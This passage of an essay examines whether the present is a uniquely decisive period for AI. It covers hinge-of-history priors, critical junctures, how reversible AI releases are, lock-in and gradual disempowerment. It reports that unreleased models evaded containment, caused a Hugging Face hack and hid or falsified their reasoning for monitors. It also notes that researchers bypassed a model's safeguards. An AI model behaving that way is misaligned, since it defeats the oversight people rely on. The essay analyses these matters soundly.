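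The correction is right, but it doesn't make it likely that we are at the hinge. Starting from 1 in 77,000, one would still need a Bayes factor of more than 8,000 to reach 10%. MacAskill also has a partial answer. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that we are at the hinge, and gives humanity an even chance of getting through it, must give about 50% to the combined claim that we are at the hinge and have an astronomical future. MacAskill's low prior does apply to that combined claim, but his answer doesn't work against someone who thinks humanity will probably fail.

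### The record of growing knowledge

MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that people have become more influential over time as knowledge and moral understanding have grown. Both will probably keep growing, so he expects later people to be more influential than we are. He asks whether a well-educated European in 1600 should have tried to improve the distant future directly or passed their money on to us. That person would have believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was part of the natural order, and would have known nothing of most threats to human survival and been unable to reduce them. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out that a nuclear winter was possible.

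If you have a 60% chance of using some resources well and your successor, who has better judgment, has an 80% chance, it is worth giving up as much as a fifth of the full benefit of using them well to let your successor decide.

Mogensen points out that if this trend is real, we live at the most influential time so far, and MacAskill's first argument gives us reason to distrust claims of that kind. He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear, because MacAskill treats recruiting altruists as investment but seems to treat changing a society's values as direct spending. And a donor has to compare spending with investing at the same moment, so if the good that people can do by each method has risen at the same rate, the trend gives no reason to prefer either today.

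This last criticism is the most damaging to MacAskill's practical advice, but it doesn't refute his historical claim. People do understand the consequences of their actions better than they did in 1600. For decisions about AI, the argument also works only if later, wiser people still have a choice to make. MacAskill's model counts the annual risk of extinction or lock-in separately, as a discount on the future, so low influentialness alone doesn't show that waiting is safe.

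### Whether the danger is temporary

One argument that the present is special, despite a low prior, is that humanity is going through a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, people acquired the power to destroy themselves before the wisdom to handle it, and the danger will become very low if they survive the next few centuries. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) at one in six. He attributes nearly two thirds of that risk to misaligned superintelligence.

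Thorstad (2023), who also doubts that AI progress will keep accelerating, examines what follows if the danger doesn't fall. *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model by Ord in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving this century is then worth v/r, counting all the centuries that may follow. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f prevents extinction with probability f·r, so its value is f·r × v/r = f·v, which doesn't depend on r. When the risk is higher, the action prevents extinction with a higher probability, but the future it saves is likely to be shorter. Cutting the danger by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth as much as one century of human life, whether the danger is 20% or 2%.

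The result is very different if the danger is temporary. The table gives Thorstad's values, in centuries of human life, for a 10% cut in this century's risk. He assumes that each perilous century carries a 20% risk.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 20 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
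| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

If AI makes only one century dangerous and the risk afterwards is 0.1%, the same formula gives about 20. The case for treating this century as uniquely important therefore depends on the risk falling soon to a very low level.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk of extinction to fall sharply. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how this would happen or why it would cut the risk a hundredfold. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. His model treats consumption as the source of danger, but most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 this century, and a hostile superintelligence could probably reach Mars.

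He sets aside the argument that matters most here as too complicated for one paper. That argument is that advanced AI might itself end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. His challenge shows how much defenders of the time of perils view have to establish, but it leaves open whether AI could end the danger. Extinction is still a serious matter in his model, because even if the danger never falls, a 10% cut in the risk is worth a tenth of the value of a century of human life.

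### What an intelligence explosion would change

MacAskill thinks the best evidence that we live at the hinge of history is that economic and technological progress is unusually fast and can't stay so for long. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast progress also brings many inventions in a short time, which makes a decisive one more likely. He writes that anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that we are in the most influential 10,000 years. But this doesn't favour our century over the next few dozen. Divided equally among 100 centuries, 10% comes to 0.1% each, the bottom of the range he gave in 2019.

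In 2025 MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. They expect this to bring many consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. If AI brings most of the remaining fast progress into this century, most of the 10% would fall in this century too, a hundred times more than in the earlier calculation. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion this century would then arrive at about 5% for this century.

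The argument for leaving matters to wiser successors is also weaker, because the successors may have only a few years to become wiser. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people can't always leave these decisions to later AI systems either. But MacAskill warned in the earlier paper that rapid change makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which reduces the good that anyone can do at such a time.

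So the 2025 argument is compatible with the low prior. It gives a specific reason to move away from that prior, but the reason is only as strong as the evidence that AI research will keep accelerating. The argument also describes many important choices in a short period, with no single choice deciding everything.

### Short periods with long legacies

Political scientists call such periods critical junctures, and identifying one doesn't require comparing it with the whole of the future. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen define them as relatively short periods in which people's choices are substantially more likely than usual to affect some outcome. During a juncture, the usual constraints loosen and powerful people have more options. Afterwards, the institutions they set up make it hard to change course.

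"Short" means short compared with the legacy. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. To compare rival candidates, Capoccia and Kelemen suggest a score:

(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁/T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. They offer the score as an aid to thinking and don't expect historians to calculate it.

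One history can contain several critical junctures. Suppose that two years of decisions raise the chance of some outcome from 10% to 60%, and that the outcome follows 40 years later. Those two years score about 1.0 on this measure. If another two years of decisions, ending 18 years before the outcome, raise its chance from 60% to 95%, they score about 0.7, so both periods are critical. A study of pension systems in Italy and the Netherlands analysed two critical junctures in each country.

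A juncture is always critical for something in particular. A few years can be critical for a country's political parties without changing its type of government. The late 2020s could likewise be critical for how governments oversee AI laboratories but ordinary for how hospitals adopt AI. A person can therefore accept much of the normal technology view and still think that some institutions are going through a period that will shape them for decades.

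A critical juncture also doesn't have to end in change. Capoccia and Kelemen still count a period as critical if people seriously considered a different course and narrowly rejected it, and they warn that historians who study only the cases of change will draw the wrong lessons. Even if the world of 2035 looks much like today's, people may have come close to a disastrous decision about AI.

The concept of a critical juncture is harder to apply to the present. Historians can see how long a past decision's legacy lasted, but nobody can yet know this for a decision about AI. The concept also excludes cases in which an outcome becomes steadily more likely until it passes a tipping point, because then no short period gives people unusual influence. If people lose control over AI in this way, there may be no critical juncture.

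## Which AI decisions can be taken back

Even a one-time choice is not momentous in James's sense if people can reverse it. Their ability to do so depends on whether undoing it is physically possible, how difficult or expensive that would be, who would have to agree, and how quickly the difficulty or expense grows while people wait. Someone who has sold a house can in principle buy it back, but only if the new owner agrees, and the price may rise every year.

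### Releasing a model and holding it back

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Once a company has published the weights, it can't undo the decision. It can delete the files from its own website but not from other people's computers, and it can't find out who has them.

How much it matters that publishing a model is irreversible depends on what would have happened otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that publicly available models trail the best ones by only months. If somebody else would have published an equally capable model four months later, the decision to publish only made that capability public four months sooner. Attackers can do a lot of permanent damage in four months, but publishing a capability that would otherwise have stayed secret is much worse. This justification is weaker if every company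 uses it, since the gap is short partly because companies keep publishing.

A company can reverse a decision to hold a model back by releasing it later, but it usually keeps using the model itself, and holding the model back doesn't undo any harm from that use. Mills reports that the strongest unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

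A company can also lose the choice if someone steals the model's weights. Anthropic (2026), explaining a change to its safety policy, cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that it is "currently not possible" to secure a model against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. Training a model and locking it away therefore keeps the decision open only as long as no such attacker makes stealing it a top priority. There are no trained weights to steal until the first stage of training begins, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed that stage for a recent model to allow for more security.

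### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of partners. Three days later the US government in effect forced both off the market. It did so with a letter to Anthropic alone, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm briefing. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models.

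The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it decided to switch off both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model responded at 9:57 that evening and was unavailable at 9:59, according to his *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026).

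On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that this effectively restored the status quo. The withdrawal was easy to reverse because the weights had never left computers controlled by Anthropic or its partners, and only the company and the government had to agree.

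Some changes lasted longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

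Withdrawing a hosted model also can't recall what users have already obtained from it or undo the consequences. In this case that was probably not much. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report, including much weaker models of its own and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model the letter didn't cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. But if Fable 5 had given people a dangerous new ability, the letter would have kept it only from later users, because everyone who had asked in the first three days would already have had it.

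### Undoing restrictions and promises

Governments can lift restrictions too, though not always quickly. In the 1990s the US government controlled the export of encryption software, proposed that all such software contain a back door for officials, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Rolling back these restrictions took years and, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, both court rulings and executive action. Meanwhile, protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of RSA, a widely used encryption method. Unlike the restrictions, that code could not have been withdrawn once it was public.

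The two researchers worry that emergency powers over AI would become permanent. Their example is dynamite, whose use by terrorists helped to expand government surveillance. Controls on encryption had rich, well-organised opponents because online shops and banks needed it, whereas surveillance often falls on people who don't know about it. Whether a government would take back a restriction on AI may therefore depend less on the law's wording than on whether the people it burdens know about it and can organise.

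Companies can reverse their own restraint much faster. In its safety policy, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, saying that it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no single company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

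Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old commitment was weaker than it sounded. The old policy began with strong protections, but a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax them if competitors didn't have equivalent ones. Anthropic now begins with weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead, though it kept all the protections already in place.

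Anthropic didn't need any outsider's agreement to make this change and wouldn't need it to reverse the change. It revised the policy three more times by the end of May, so it could restore the pledge to the text within weeks. Credibility would be harder to restore, because people could doubt a second pledge more easily than the first. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments. A promise to stop will hold under pressure only if the company needs someone else's consent to drop it.

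### Collingridge's dilemma

In all these cases people could see roughly what they would be reversing, but with a new technology they often can't. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the smog or the lead in the petrol. Now everybody can see the damage, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things too.

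Collingridge thought that better forecasting wouldn't solve this, and advised people instead to make decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. If such a decision is mistaken, people find out quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does only small damage that they can soon repair. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists what he thought made a technology inflexible: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. A large AI data centre has all of them too, but it is somewhat more flexible than a half-built reactor because its owner can run different software on it.

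He also blamed competition. When rivals race to improve the same design, they stop looking for alternatives and become less able to criticise what they are doing. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. It did not argue that pausing had become a bad idea.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money. A company can't spend its whole budget on looking for errors. To decide how much to spend, it needs some idea of how bad the errors could be, which Collingridge said it can't have. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. If people knew nothing about a technology's future, Croy argues, they might as well choose a path at random. But he thinks they usually know something. For example, the effects of an electric car were much easier to foresee in 1990 than those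 of the car had been in 1908. He wants developers to include some corrigible options among those they pursue, but doesn't require every option to be corrigible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, likewise finds that the tension between knowledge and control is much worse for some issues than for others.

Croy is right that the advice can't entirely replace prediction, but some choices about AI need very little prediction. For example, a company can correct a model it hosts more easily than one whose weights it has published, and we can know this without forecasting how much harm the model will do.

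The advice is harder to apply to finding mistakes than to fixing them. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely, or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them. If so, a company may learn of an error late even if the error is quick to fix. Anthropic made one kind of mistake easier to find when it began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could check for past misuse. It says the rule puts it at some disadvantage with customers, as Collingridge would have expected.

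### Why people keep using things they would not choose again

A decision can become harder to reverse even when nobody defends it. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) explains the layout of the modern keyboard this way. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 because its metal typebars kept jamming. By the start of the 1880s, Americans owned perhaps 5,000 machines with his QWERTY layout, and inventors had already designed typewriters that couldn't jam. Then touch typing arrived, and teachers taught it on QWERTY. By the mid-1890s, QWERTY was becoming the standard, just as the jamming problem that had led to it disappeared.

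David gives three conditions for this kind of lock-in. The parts of the system must fit each other, as a typist's training must fit the machine. The system must become more useful or cheaper as more people adopt it. And people must have made investments that they can't easily transfer. Manufacturers built the keyboard typists already knew, because typists couldn't change their habits and keyboards could be changed cheaply. This is an example of path dependence, in which early events, including accidents, shape an outcome long afterwards.

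The economist Brian Arthur turned the idea into a model. People arrive one at a time and choose technology A or B, and each person's payoff depends on how many people chose the same technology before them. The table uses figures from a version of the model reproduced in Puffert's *Path Dependence*.

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from choosing A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
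| Payoff from choosing B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person chooses A because it yields 10 and B yields 4. Everyone after that does the same, since B still has no users and yields only 4. After 90 people, A yields 19, although B would yield 31 if they had all chosen it. Going back has become harder, because anyone who now chooses B on their own gives up 15, compared with 6 at the beginning, and the number of people who would have to move together has grown from one to 91.

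The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think such traps are rare in real markets. Someone who owns B and can see how good it will become can sell it below cost until enough people use it, then raise the price. They accept that history affects outcomes, and that people sometimes end up with something they regret because they couldn't have known better or because switching would cost more than it gained. But they say nobody has shown a case in which people could have profitably fixed a bad outcome and didn't. They also doubt the US Navy experiments David cited, in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost within ten days, and they cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most.

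Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right that the Dvorak keyboard is at most slightly better than QWERTY. Puffert replies that they never answered David's account of how QWERTY won, which depended on independent typing teachers. He adds that the interesting cases are those in which nobody could foresee the payoffs, so the owner of the better technology wouldn't have known it was worth subsidising. Such mistakes may not be market failures, but people still have to live with them. James's test is whether a decision can be reversed, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could have known better.

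For AI, the escape that Liebowitz and Margolis describe works best where the buyer gets the benefit. The owner of a better coding assistant has a strong incentive to win customers from a worse one. But suppose one way of building AI systems makes them easier to oversee, and the main benefit goes to people who never buy anything from the company that builds them. No seller can recover an early loss by charging those people later, so a market could stay with the worse design even if everyone in it had perfect foresight.

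### How AI could make an institution permanent

Nobody enforces the QWERTY keyboard layout, and a determined government could replace it. Political institutions do defend themselves, but until now they have always eventually decayed or fallen, because rulers die and their successors want other things, officials disobey, or rivals invade. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these causes, allowing an institution to pursue the same goals for millions, possibly trillions, of years.

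They first argue that a description of the institution's goals need never change, because a computer can store it with error correction, keeping many copies in different places and repairing any that differ from the rest. But interpretations of a written constitution drift over the centuries, so the institution would also store an AI system that understands the goals in detail. When a question arose that the founders hadn't foreseen, the institution could start a copy of that system in its original state and ask for a ruling.

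To last, an institution would also need a workforce that stays loyal. AI systems could do the work of officials, police and soldiers, so the institution wouldn't need thousands of people to keep obeying it, as a human dictator does. The systems wouldn't grow old, and the institution could compare their decisions with those of fresh copies and replace any that had drifted. It would then face little danger except from outside, and little of that if it had no serious rivals and its computers were spread widely enough to survive any natural disaster.

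The three argue that lock-in would be feasible and don't predict that anyone will bring it about. Their argument also assumes that people learn to make AI systems that reliably keep the goals they are given, and that one institution, or a group acting together, becomes too strong for anyone to overthrow. These are large assumptions, and Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt both. Nobody has solved alignment yet, and if useful AI spreads slowly through thousands of organisations, it is hard to see how one of them gets so far ahead. An uncomfortable implication of the first assumption is that progress on alignment makes deliberate lock-in easier.

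Another objection is that the AI systems' values might drift. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and experience changes them. If AI systems are similar, the ones doing the work will change as they learn. Fresh copies help only up to a point, since a copy that knows nothing of the past thousand years can't judge a dispute about that period, and teaching it the history might change its values too. The institution could teach many copies the same history and look for disagreement, but that wouldn't reveal a change they all shared. However, if engineers find a way to store an AI system's goals separately from everything it learns, its values could persist without these safeguards, and so could any goals that were specified wrongly.

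MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that events short of extinction could also have effects that last into the distant future, though some philosophers who care most about that future doubt it. His examples include AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and people's ability to alter themselves in lasting ways. He thinks people are fairly likely to develop such things within our lifetimes, though he writes in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that he is not very confident of this.

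A locked-in institution would be irreversible because of who would have to agree to change it, even though its computers could still be smashed. Anyone trying to change it would have to persuade or defeat AI systems designed to refuse, whereas someone who wants to replace QWERTY has to persuade typists, who have nothing against a better keyboard. The argument has too many uncertain steps to show that this outcome is likely, but a decision to give AI systems control of force on terms that no person can later revoke would fully meet James's test of irreversibility.

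### Making a decision easier to reverse

How reversible a decision is depends partly on its design, so people can often make it easier to reverse before making it. This preserves option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Staged release, which Anthropic began with Mythos Preview, is one way to keep a release reversible. A mistake at an early stage affects fewer people, and the company can still withdraw the model. But trusted partners won't use a model as criminals would, and early testing misses some problems. Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet the Amazon report reached the government within three days of the launch. Staging also stops working once a company publishes the weights, so publication should come last, if at all.

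A legislature can give a law an expiry date. The law then ends unless enough legislators agree to renew it, instead of continuing until enough agree to repeal it. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it didn't renew the ban when it expired in 2004. Expiry dates are less effective when renewal becomes routine. Congress set a 2005 end date for several surveillance powers that it created after the attacks of September 2001, then extended some of them repeatedly until 2020. An expiry date would address part of Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about emergency powers over AI. Expiry dates suit restrictions whose main danger is that they outlive their purpose, but they suit a ban on something irreversible much less well, because a deadlocked legislature could let the ban lapse, and a later vote couldn't undo what happened in the meantime.

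The third measure is the ability to halt a system, which people should test before they need it. The events of 12 June were an unplanned test, and the speed was encouraging. In less than five hours, Anthropic switched off a model that it had offered to hundreds of millions of people, and Willison's script got back a message telling him to use an older one. But Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, so it had to cut off everybody, and officials may hesitate to order such a broad halt. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute, and it complained that the letter gave no details of the danger.

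That evening tested only the easiest case, in which a company stops serving customers and nothing resists. It shows little about a model that is hard to contain inside the lab, or one that the company relies on for its own work. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and stopping a system becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it. A more useful drill would be to shut down the model a company's own researchers are using that day, without warning, and record how long the shutdown takes and how soon somebody asks for an exception.

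## How many small decisions can add up to one large one

Each exception to a shutdown drill might be sensible, for example when a team is close to a deadline or a customer is waiting. But a company that grants enough exceptions may end up unable to switch off its own model, even though nobody decided to give up that ability.

This is a problem for the normal technology view, according to which thousands of organisations will decide over many years how much to rely on AI. If every decision is small, no single mistake has to be fatal. But the decisions are safe only if people can see their combined effect and still change it.

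### The case for small steps

In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) described how an official might make policy on inflation. In theory, the official would rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and compare every possible policy, including the abolition of all markets. That would take enormous research and calculation. In practice, the official picks one or two goals and compares a few familiar policies, relying on the results of similar small steps in the past. The official expects to succeed only partially and to repeat the process endlessly.

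Making decisions in small steps makes errors easier to find and fix. If a central bank raises its interest rate by a quarter of a point and inflation doesn't respond as expected, the bank has done little harm and can move the rate again. It also has some idea of what went wrong, because it changed only one thing.

The official deliberately ignores many consequences, so somebody else has to notice them. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom argued that every important interest has a watchdog, and that groups that adjust to one another often look after a society's values better than a comprehensive plan would.

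A hospital that tries an AI tool on one ward is muddling through in this sense, and it will probably learn whether the tool works before much depends on it. The method is less suited to AI research that keeps accelerating, because past steps become a poor guide to the next one. It also gives little protection to people who aren't born yet, since they can't object.

Lindblom allowed for exceptions. In a 1979 passage quoted in *Skilled Muddling* (2024), he wrote that solving complex problems usually means "practicing incrementalism more skillfully and turning away from it only rarely". Someone who holds the momentous-choice view could accept this and say that handing AI research over to AI is one of the rare cases.

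### The railway that nobody voted to close

In the 1950s, a passenger train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers. It was slow and uncomfortable, so many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway earned too little and closed the line in 1959, which dismayed the travellers whose choices had led to the closure. The economist Alfred Kahn used this case in 1966 to illustrate what he called the tyranny of small decisions, as Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts.

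Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 residents each take the train on 20 snowy days a year, at a fixed fare of $5. The railway collects $100,000, but the line costs $200,000 to run. Each resident would pay $300 a year to be sure of getting out of town in a blizzard, so the line is worth $300,000 to them in total and closing it would be a mistake. But nobody asks them for the $300. They choose only between driving and taking the train that day, and on most days driving is better. Kahn blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers make their choices.

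Human expertise could also be lost through many small decisions. A law firm that gives its junior lawyers' research to AI saves money on every case. Its clients might gladly pay to ensure that experienced lawyers can still check the AI's work in 20 years, but they can't buy that when they pay by the case. A firm that trains juniors anyway may lose them to a rival. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues add in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people may stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it, which makes the replacement more likely.

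The travellers' dismay is weak evidence that closing the line was a mistake, because people can complain without paying anything to keep it open. Kahn's problem can also be remedied by asking people the larger question of whether they would pay to keep the line. The railway could have sold annual passes, or the town could have voted on a subsidy, but someone has to think of asking before the line closes.

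### A thousand reasonable steps

Kahn's trouble arose from the choices of many travellers, but the philosopher Warren Quinn described a person who gets into similar trouble alone, knowing fully where each step leads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) sets out this puzzle of the self-torturer.

A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he can try them all, but he then has to return to his current setting and either stay there or move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently go back down.

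At setting 0 he has no pain and no money from the device. Setting 1 feels the same and pays $10,000, so he moves up. A week later, setting 2 feels the same as setting 1 and pays another $10,000, so he moves up again. The same reasoning applies at setting 500, when he has earned $5 million, and at setting 999. After about 19 years he has $10 million and is in excruciating pain. He would give all the money back to return to setting 0.

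He can try setting 1,000 every week, so he doesn't lack information. His preferences form a loop, so no setting is best. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn thought most people resemble this man in some way. For example, very many bites of food will make you look fatter, even though no single bite will.

By James's tests, each turn of the dial is trivial, because so little depends on it. Yet the whole sequence ruins the man's health, and he can't undo it. If he checked separately whether each turn was momentous, he would approve all thousand.

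Some philosophers deny that each step is harmless. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss an answer by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who imagine the man describing each setting many times. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4%. Some adjacent settings must differ in this way, because the two ends of the dial feel so different. Each such difference is evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more, and at some point the extra pain outweighs another $10,000.

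Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with the example of smoking. If each cigarette adds a little damage, a smoker might reach a point where the next one isn't worth it. But suppose each cigarette instead has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, say 1 in 100,000. Someone who smokes 20 a day for 40 years then has about a 95% chance of getting cancer, even though no cigarette was more dangerous than the one before. To avoid that risk, the smoker has to refuse some cigarette that looked worth smoking on its own.

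Decisions about AI could follow either pattern. People who keep measuring may notice the total growing if each decision does a little damage, but they may get no warning if each carries a small risk of disaster. Suppose that every release of a more capable model has an independent 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Fifty releases then have about a 40% chance of causing at least one. The first 49 have a 61% chance of causing none, and each success would look like evidence that the next release is safe.

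Quinn's own answer was that the self-torturer should choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. But when he gets there, one more step will still look better. Tenenbaum and Raffman say he has a "vague project", one that isn't completed at any definite moment, such as writing a novel. No single wasted morning ruins a novel, but enough of them will, so a writer has to work on some mornings even though no particular morning is essential. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, is willing to grant that each advance would best satisfy the man's preferences, but denies that he should always advance.

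If any of these three answers is right, the man can't wait to stop until a step looks wrong in itself. An AI company could set a stopping point in advance by limiting what it will build until it has certain safeguards. Anthropic had such a limit and dropped it, partly because its rivals were still developing AI.

### Deciding and drifting

In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit asks how people make decisions that change who they are. She says that someone is "opting" when they face a choice that will transform their beliefs and values, can't be reversed, and is known to them to be both. One of her examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne to marry. A person who opts also keeps thinking about the life they turned down, and may judge their own life against it.

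Someone who is "drifting" knows they are making decisions but not that any of them is big. They take one step at a time and see only afterwards that the steps settled the course of their life. She cites research suggesting that lawbreakers often drift into criminal careers this way, without ever deciding on a life of crime.

Ullmann-Margalit was writing about personal decisions and explicitly left out those of statesmen, but organisations can drift too. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as output rose. The company had ordered only the higher output, and perhaps nobody chose the lower level of review. Quality didn't visibly suffer, so an official who was muddling through would call the policy a success. That might be right, but the company may no longer have enough people who understand its code.

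Ullmann-Margalit thinks it reasonable to break a big decision into small steps when each step is reversible, so small steps aren't always a sign of drifting. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post. Releasing an AI model in stages follows the same approach. She calls it self-deception when someone treats the first step on an irreversible course as an ordinary decision. The two can look alike from outside, but a company can check which it is doing by trying to reverse a step.

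She also suspects that people sometimes escape a hard choice by persuading themselves that they have no choice. Calling advanced AI inevitable could have that effect, whether or not it is true.

A society that drifts may not regret the result. *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of her essay, mentions a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who were parents. He eventually had a child, became boring and was happy. It isn't clear whether his earlier or his later self should judge the decision. Similarly, if people come to depend on AI for most of their thinking and say they like it, their approval won't show whether they should have let it happen.

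### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a risk "decisive" when the danger is one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. She quotes Ord's claim that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In what she calls "accumulative" risk, smaller harms gradually weaken a society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

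In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. For example, people who can't tell real news from fake will struggle to agree on a response to unemployment. Society could become this vulnerable without passing through a critical juncture. If an attack on the grid then caused it to collapse, historians might call the attack the decisive moment, although the same attack would have done limited damage 15 years earlier.

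Kasirzadeh presents this as a thought experiment, so it shows how such a collapse could happen but not how likely it is. It still exposes a weakness in relying on resilience, because these harms wear resilience down.

Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't depend on a collapse, argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't run without people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. By the paper's figures, labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

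If AI does this work, people lose the protection of being needed, even if nobody votes to remove it. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it. A firm that closely supervises its AI systems may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human officials may fall behind a rival state. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual systems obey their designers wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

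Kulveit and colleagues also explain why an obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, could backfire. People would have enough to live on, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison is suggestive but incomplete. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive large revenues that don't come from taxpayers. However, Norway still needs its people to work, and a fully automated state would not.

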